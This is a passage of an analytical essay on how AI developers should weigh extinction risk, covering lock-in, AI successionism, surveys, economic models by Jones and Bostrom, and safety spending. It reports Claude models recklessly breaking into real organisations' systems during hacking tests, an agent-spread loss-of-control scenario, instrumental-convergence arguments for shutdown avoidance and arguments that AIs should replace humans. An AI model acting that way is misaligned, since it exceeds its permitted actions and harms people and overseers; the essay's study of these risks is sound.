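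The example depends on the danger being small. If the chance of extinction were 5%, the two options would be equal. At 10%, refusing would be worth only 90, and the government would be the better choice. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could therefore agree with MacAskill and Assadi in principle and still accept large losses of freedom to prevent extinction.

Maxipok would be a reliable guide if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as it could be. People could then make much difference only by making the good kind more likely. Bostrom has suggested that good enough civilizations may approach the best path over time, but MacAskill and Assadi are skeptical. A dictator who ruled the world forever might find out what was right and not care, or avoid finding out. Rival groups might also divide up the stars and use them in very different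 ways, so that the value of the future as a whole fell between the two extremes.

They also consider the idea that value has an upper limit, which any pleasant and lasting civilization would almost reach. Survival would then be most of what matters. But it is hard to believe that badness has a limit too, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, even a tiny chance of a vast hell could make human survival bad on balance.

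MacAskill and Assadi think that some group is at least as likely to lock in its values or institutions this century as humanity is to go extinct. AI could make lock-in possible because a system that enforces a constitution could copy itself and check each copy against the original, so its goals would never drift. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the argument, replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would destroy more than 90% of the future's value. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes, which maxipok, the rule of prioritizing existential risk reduction, already covers. If so, a developer following maxipok has as much reason to worry about who will control its models as about whether the models will kill everyone.

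MacAskill gives the positive case in Forethought's *Better Futures*, which separates the chance of surviving this century from the value of the future if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but would then achieve only 10% of what it could. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible one. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, while achieving everything possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80%.

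Several participants in the 2025 debate thought that improving the future mattered more than preventing extinction but was much harder. One pointed out that visions of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree on preventing extinction, and a company has more standing to act on a shared goal like that than on its own picture of a good society.

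### AI successors

The argument so far has assumed that future people would be human, but the total view does not require this. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that this makes the view dangerous at AI companies, where the essay says many influential employees lean towards total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximize total well-being across all beings that can feel. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than humans while using less energy, the theory would favor giving them the resources that humans need to live. A utilitarian might then accept some risk of human extinction to preserve the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs.

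Some views that the essay attacks come close to this. Carl Shulman and Bostrom have written that total well-being would be much greater in a world populated by digital "super-beneficiaries", although they also describe a compromise in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to get moral questions right. Others welcome replacement because they see greater intelligence as the natural next step in evolution. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has said that "we should not resist succession", and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly argued to Musk that AIs should replace humans.

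The essay has weaker evidence about how common such views are. It relies on estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of people working in AI would accept extinction because AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because it will be fitter to survive. It also lists friendships and marriages between AI staff and leading effective altruists, but these reveal little about what anyone would do, and the essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It criticizes Tom Davidson for writing that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, adds that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and calls on humanists to take the lead instead.

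The essay's philosophical point does not depend on those numbers. Bostrom's astronomical totals count lives regardless of whose they are, so they cannot explain why the survivors should be human. The organizers of the 2025 debate defined "our extinction" as the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. Some participants objected that under this definition, an AI could kill every human without causing extinction.

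People who want humans to be succeeded also disagree about what should succeed them. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term "AI successionism" obscures a larger group who reject replacement by separate machines but want to become "posthumans" themselves, for example by uploading their minds to computers. Public remarks can be hard to classify. In October 2026 Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, writes that many readers thought he meant that AI should replace humans. Musk did not say, however, that humans should die.

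Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a strong reply to those who would welcome AI successors. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that they care about all minds, including artificial ones, and hope humanity will one day build minds greater than its own. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to kill everyone and then create nothing of value. They think it might not be conscious and, even if it were, would probably not want other minds to flourish. It would more likely take over every resource within reach and prevent other civilizations from arising. Someone who gives AI well-being as much weight as human well-being should therefore also want developers to hold back.

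This removes the conflict only as long as the forecast holds. If a developer learned to build AIs that reliably flourished, a total utilitarian could again favor them over humans. The AI Frontiers essay proposes Eigenism, a theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. That would justify putting living humans ahead of AIs, as parents put their own children ahead of strangers. It would also give less weight to people born thousands of years from now, so a developer that adopted it could no longer rely on most of the 10^16 lives in Bostrom's sum.

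## How likely extinction from AI is

The risk of extinction should guide a developer's choices only if AI could plausibly cause it, however bad extinction would be. Nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from AI using past cases, because no technology has caused human extinction. Instead, people estimate it by reasoning about what more capable systems would do, asking experts, and watching how current models behave.

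### The argument in three steps

The usual argument for a substantial risk is that developers will soon build AI systems more capable than people, that some of these systems will have aims nobody intended, and that people will fail to correct or stop them. This argument covers only loss of control, and any risk from misuse would add to the total.

To support the first step, that AI will become extremely powerful, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* cites scaling laws, which predict how much a model's accuracy improves with more computing power for training. AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves could then speed up progress. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could be dangerous enough.

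Critics reply that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep rising, so a system could improve at many separate skills without becoming superior overall. Others have argued that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human writing to train them on. These practical objections have become weaker. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that the leading developers think they could be close to automating AI research. Employees may overrate their own products, but these employees were asking for ways to slow down, so their statement is unlikely to be advertising. The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity still stands, but it offers limited comfort, because an AI that thought exactly like a person but a million times faster would be formidable even if we didn't call it more intelligent.

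The second step starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what we want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, combine this difficulty with instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and keep its goals unchanged. For example, a system told to cure a disease has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it could not then find the cure. Cappelen and his co-authors add that companies want AI workers that will help them beat competitors, so developers will deliberately train systems to pursue some people's interests against other people's.

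Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that conflicting goals rarely lead to annihilation. Countries constantly compete for power but seldom try to wipe each other out. An AI might want some power and still care a little about people, which could be enough for them to survive. In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that countries hold back partly because they fear retaliation, and people could not credibly threaten a vastly stronger AI. They concede that philosophers still disagree about how far instrumental convergence goes. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to seek power, but that reason may not outweigh everything else the AI cares about, so the second step is the least certain of the three.

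Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie dispute the third step in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that an AI would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have good reason to keep them alive. They say it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that humanity would have many chances to stop before building one. Steven Pinker simply advises against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer.

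Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that people will have chances to intervene before AI causes extinction, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They think it fails for any checkpoint after superintelligence, because by then the system could hack or persuade its way past people. They find earlier checkpoints more promising, but developers would have to recognize a dangerous model in advance and agree not to build it. When an open letter in 2023 asked for a six-month pause, no frontier developer joined.

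This reply deals better with coordination than with electricity. Swoboda and colleagues infer from the definition of superintelligence that it could get resources without human help. But hacking a bank does not keep a chip factory running, and an AI that killed everyone before it had robots to maintain power stations would soon stop working. AI's dependence on human workers therefore makes sudden extinction in the next few years less likely, but it gives less protection once companies have automated most physical work.

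Swoboda and colleagues also examine the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that AI is dangerous only when combined with human carelessness, malice or poor judgment, so society should work on those instead. They reply that if every mistake counts as frailty, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix. People might also get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence.

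Even good oversight might fail eventually. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, point out that safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, and that causing damage takes less precision than preventing all of it. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have about a 1% chance of failing within a decade but a 63% chance within a thousand years. They also compare some safety measures to giving chalk to a climber who is bound to fall, which only lets her fall from higher up. A measure that prevented small AI accidents could postpone the first serious failure until systems were more powerful. The comparison assumes that a serious failure is certain, and it leaves out what developers might learn in the extra time.

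### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity by considering four ways humanity might survive. Powerful AI might prove too hard to build (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban the research (a cultural plateau). Powerful AI might have no goal that leads it to destroy people (alignment, in a weaker sense than doing what its developers intend). Or people might reliably detect and disable any system that did have such a goal (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the four chances of failure to get the chance of destruction.

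The table gives their examples. Each percentage is the chance that a safeguard works if those to its left have failed.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
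| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the chance of destruction is at least 5%, because anyone who puts it lower must be very confident in some of the safeguards. For example, someone who sees an 80% chance that AI progress will plateau, for technical or cultural reasons, must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of preventing destruction to get the risk down to 5%. These figures cover a few thousand years, and "destruction" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, so the chance of extinction soon could be lower.

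The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the list may leave out ways to survive, such as aligned AIs restraining hostile ones. A fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working after the others failed would halve every figure in the last column. Cappelen and his co-authors accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that the bound is far too high. The method is most useful for finding where people disagree. Two people whose totals differ by a factor of thousands may find that they mostly disagree about whether governments could agree on a ban.

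### What surveys found

In the best-known survey, from late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, and their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

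The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median describes a typical researcher. But someone who thought each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it accounts for the chance that the alarmed minority is correct.

Wording also changed the answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% when the question specified the next 100 years. When the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, although one cause cannot be more likely than all causes together. Different people answered each version, but the gap suggests that many had no firm estimate and responded partly to what the question brought to mind. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports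 that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. None of these questions separated extinction from disempowerment or other comparably bad outcomes.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. If a fifth of a field is worried and worried people are twice as likely to reply, a third of the replies will come from worried people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey leaned towards alarm. The survey could instead have understated concern if busy researchers at frontier companies were both more worried and less likely to answer. Self-selection was extreme at the public event at Harvard, where the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk. Before the event, audience members answered an adapted version of the question,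 and their mean answer was 50.5%. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) argued with each other for months. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that were settled within a few years, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to extinction. Both groups also made their forecasts before the rapid AI progress of the last four years.

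*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a newer University College London project that approached more than 4,000 researchers, and answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. These results seem to conflict but are compatible, since someone unconcerned about extinction may still want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks. Neither result is an estimate of the chance of extinction.

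*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer was 10.2%, and their answers varied far less than the human researchers' had. This adds little evidence about the risk itself, because the models learned from much of the same human writing, which makes their answers closer to one repeated opinion than to 241 independent ones.

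### Insiders' estimates

Several people at frontier developers have given figures of around 10%, but for different outcomes. Hubinger's claim is the boldest, covering the death of all humans within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called this "ridiculously high". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports the remark without giving a time period. Amodei's earlier range of 10–25% was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him. That could include disasters that most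 people survive.

These numbers are judgments, not measured frequencies. We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days given a 10% chance of rain, but we can't check Hubinger's estimate this way. If people are still alive in 2036, that will fit an estimate of 10% almost as well as one of 0.1%. Insiders' opinions are worth hearing because they know about unreleased models, but many of them went into safety research because they were already worried.

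This is a reason to treat the numbers as rough, not to replace them with zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without a large set of past launches to count, when someone still had to decide whether to launch. Very low estimates need justification too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a tiny probability estimate means little if the chance that the argument behind it is wrong is larger than the estimate itself. Suppose the strong optimist in the table admits a 5% chance that the reasoning is flawed and that the moderate optimist is right instead. The chance of destruction then rises from 0.01% to about 0.32%.

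### The 2026 break-ins

Models' behavior provides evidence that doesn't depend on forecasts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behavior misaligned because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

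The incidents support a mild form of the argument's second step. Nobody wanted the models to attack real companies, but the models gave too much weight to finishing the task and too little to the risk of harm. The incidents also bear on the third step, because the barrier between the models and the outside world failed because of an ordinary human mistake, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne would expect.

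The four cases cannot show how likely extinction is. People had given the models hacking tasks with a false description of the situation, and the models were carrying out those tasks rather than pursuing a plan of their own to gain power or avoid shutdown. A reckless system that people can still stop is very different from one that resists being stopped. The four cases also do not give a failure rate without the number of tests that went normally.

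OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July led the company to pause some of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has since described how AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, and called a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". The break-ins make the early parts of that scenario more believable, but they provide much less evidence about whether such agents would go on to kill everyone.

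### How precise the estimate must be

A developer needs to know how much of the total risk its own project adds. The table is for a hypothetical project that accounts for 1% of all extinction risk from AI and would save a million lives in other ways. It applies the three readings of "top priority" across the range of estimates, treating each estimate as a chance of extinction, although some also cover other outcomes.

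| Total risk | Source of the estimate | Expected deaths from the project | Absolute priority | Cap of 1 in a million | Weighting by lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Strong optimist | 8,300 | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| 0.38% | Median superforecaster | 315,000 | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| 5% | Median in the AI Impacts survey | 4.2 million | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| 10% | Hubinger and Nanda, at least | 8.3 million | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
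| 65.6% | Pessimist | 54 million | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

Under absolute priority, the developer's choice here is the same for any total risk above zero, and under the cap it is the same for any total above 0.01%. Under either rule, it therefore doesn't matter whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Under weighted priority, the choice changes at about 1.2%, which is between the superforecasters' estimate and the typical AI researcher's. For a project that would save ten million lives, it changes at about 12%, so even the difference between Hubinger's lower limit and the survey's mean would affect the choice.

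The dividing line also depends on *L*. With the 52 billion lives implied by Thorstad's model, weighted priority forbids the original project at any total above about 0.2%. With Bostrom's 10^16 lives, the line falls to one in 100 million, so weighted priority gives the same answer as absolute priority for almost any estimate.

The project's 1% share of the risk is as uncertain as the total risk and matters just as much. If that share were close to zero because a rival would build the same system anyway, weighted priority could allow the project even on the pessimist's estimate.

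## What would be given up by putting survival first

The argument's fourth premise concerns *C*, everything a developer gives up by being cautious. The largest loss is probably time. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging, and AI might prevent many of these deaths if it sped up medicine enough. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a century of scientific progress in a decade. If developers slow down for a year, the cures, discoveries and extra income arrive about a year later, and some people die in the meantime. Safety work also uses computers and researchers that could otherwise improve products or serve customers.

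### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones modeled this tradeoff. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a risk of extinction *d*. If consumption starts at 1, after *T* years it is e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*dT*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever. Let *u*(*c*) be a person's well-being from a year of consumption *c*. Society should choose the *T* that maximizes expected well-being:

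e^(−*dT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*))

Using the AI slightly longer loses *d* × *u*(*c*), because everyone might die. It gains *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the loss equals the gain. Dividing both by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives Jones's rule:

*d* × *v* = *g*, where *v* = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*))

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. The rule doesn't depend on population size, because a larger population means more people who gain from growth and more who could die.

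Suppose *g* is 10%, *d* is 1% and *v* is 6. Another year of AI then adds 0.10 years of consumption, against an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 0.06, so society should continue. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10, where the loss equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and *v* rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. Raising *v* from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the best policy carries a 33% risk of extinction.

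Many economists think extra consumption loses value faster than this. They measure the rate with a number called gamma, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If gamma is 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. The table shows Jones's results.

| Gamma | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
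| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If *d* is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, whatever gamma is, because even in the first year the loss (0.12) exceeds the gain (0.10). The threshold is a risk of about 1.7% a year, or 15% over ten years. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade could be above or below it. Jones calls his two values of *d* "completely made up", and the 10% growth he assumes is five times the historical American rate. With 5% growth, the threshold would fall to about 8% over ten years.

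### If AI also lengthens life

In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time extinction risk when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

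| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When gamma is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. With a gamma of 2, well-being today is 6 on the model's scale, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. A one-in-seven risk of losing everything would cancel out that gain. Ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, so the highest acceptable risk is one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

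Longer lives change the answer because an extra year of life does not lose its value the way an extra dollar does. As society cares more about later generations, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but it can exceed 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because all those generations would live longer too.

That last result assumes that people who turn down AI now never get the longer lives. If a safer AI or ordinary medicine could provide them later, future generations would lose little from delay, but they would lose everything from extinction. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is the best choice for some parameter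 values. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument about the last 1% of people should set a lower limit on acceptable risk.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom's earlier work rests on the enormous number of future people, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he considers only people now alive and reaches a very different conclusion. He compares them to patients with a fatal condition, aging, and building superintelligence to risky surgery for it.

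Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching, so it does not justify going ahead at a 90% risk if a few years of work could reduce that risk to 10%.

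Bostrom therefore adds the option to wait. In this version, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, which matches 40 years of remaining life, and safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction every year. His formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 2% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1 month | 1.6 years |
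| 20% | None | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 20 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the top row are fractions of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall lowers a 50% risk to 45%. Waiting achieves little when research is slow, and the work is soon done when research is fast. Bostrom also tries other assumptions. Delays get longer if people dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

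He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers, let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when it resumes, or become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

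The best delay in launching superintelligence differs from person to person. An 80-year-old may not survive a five-year wait. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so they lose almost nothing by waiting a year, and any reduction in the risk of extinction makes the wait worthwhile. The best delay is also generally shorter for poor people than for rich people, because people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

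### Would people take the gamble?

Bostrom's basic calculation treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Few people choose that way, and Bostrom himself notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says he thinks people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Nobody seems to have run this survey, and people do accept dangerous operations when they are ill. But Bostrom's argument depends on healthy 30-year-olds choosing as if they had a fatal disease, and they do not feel that they have one.

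Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A surgeon asks the patient first, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people without their consent. Häggström doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Bostrom answered a similar criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that working out the tradeoffs can help whoever makes the decision but does not settle who that should be. This is a fair defense of the paper, but it also means a company cannot use the 97% figure as permission to go ahead alone.

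Other critics in the discussion objected to leaving out future generations. One argued that this omission alone determines the answer, and that earlier generations who reasoned the same way would have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not hold this view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view.

The critics also disagreed about what living people want. Some pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Others answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive still had a happy life. Both sides are partly right, because most people give more weight to their parents and children than to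 distant descendants, but still give those descendants some weight.

### One percentage point a year

Counting only people alive now leads to a common rule of thumb that slowing AI is worthwhile only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the 8.3 billion now alive. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 62 million lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation. Each year of delay would therefore have to cut the risk by about one point, rounding up, to offset those deaths.

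Bostrom's formula is stricter, requiring the first year of delay to cut a 10% risk by 2.2 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from his assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths next year, over three times the real number. The world's population is fairly young, so most people's deaths are decades away. With a death rate of 0.75%, the first year of delay needs to cut the risk by only 0.6 points. The delays in the table above are therefore probably too short.

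The value of *L* matters far more than the death rate. This table divides a year's deaths by the values of *L* discussed earlier.

| Who counts | *L* in lives | Cut in risk needed for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive now | 8.3 billion | 0.75 points |
| Five expected centuries of people (Thorstad's model) | 52 billion | 0.12 points |
| A billion years of people on Earth (Bostrom's earlier estimate) | 10^16 | Less than a millionth of a point |

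The rule is also based on the assumptions that superintelligence would end all ordinary deaths and that nothing else could. If it prevented only a quarter of them, the first figure in the table would fall to 0.19 points. Safer, specialized AI systems might meanwhile find many of the same cures. Bostrom accepts this point, writing that if people became confident that medicine would slow aging by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would harm existing people less than a ten-year delay would at current death rates.

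The rule goes wrong when safety research is slow but steady. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that risk falls by 0.9 points a year. Under the rule, developers should launch immediately, although in 50 years the risk would be only 5%. An immediate launch might suit people alive now, most of whom would be dead in 50 years, but it would be a terrible choice for everyone born later. Some critics also say that a society following the rule would probably destroy itself, because accepting a 1% risk every year would give it a 63% chance of extinction within a century. This objection assumes that people take the gamble on superintelligence every year, when they might take it only once.

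The rule can also favor delay. If three years of safety work would halve a 10% risk, the risk would fall by about 1.7 percentage points a year, and even someone who cared only about people now alive should want to wait. Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall. A developer that uses the rule to justify going ahead should have to explain why another year of safety work would reduce the risk too little to be worth the wait.

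### What safety is worth

Developers can also reduce the risk by spending more on safety, with or without a delay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value that US agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which Jones treats as posing a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

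A risk worth $100,000 to remove does not justify spending $100,000 if the money would barely reduce it. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones gives no weight to future generations here. Counting one further generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

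Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in a third of all runs, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount falls to zero if spending is five times less effective. The case for large spending therefore depends as much on whether safety research works as on how dangerous AI is.

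In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Counting all future people would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, and they think democratic governments could not adopt a policy that demanded these.

### What developers spend now

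One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the best recent figure from a frontier developer on how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

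*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. This 6% share of the whole bill would be $2.4 billion. Anthropic must spend less than that on computing for safety research, because part of the bill pays for serving customers, though salaries would add to the research's total cost. Even if five developers each spent $2.4 billion, the total would be about 4% of Jones's $310 billion.

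Other measures are rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of companies' publications. Publications are a poor guide to effort, because companies have more reason to keep capabilities research secret than safety research.

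The gap is real, but Jones's figure covers the whole of American society and is not a research budget for developers to meet. It can include income that people give up, which made up most of the Covid losses, so income lost by slowing down AI would count towards it. It would also be hard to spend $310 billion a year well in a field this small.

A developer has to decide where extra computing power for safety should come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers worsens their service now but does not delay later models. If the company takes it from capabilities research, those models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better AI.

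In Gan's main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety work, and doing much of that work early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how quickly computing power produces safety, which nobody has measured.

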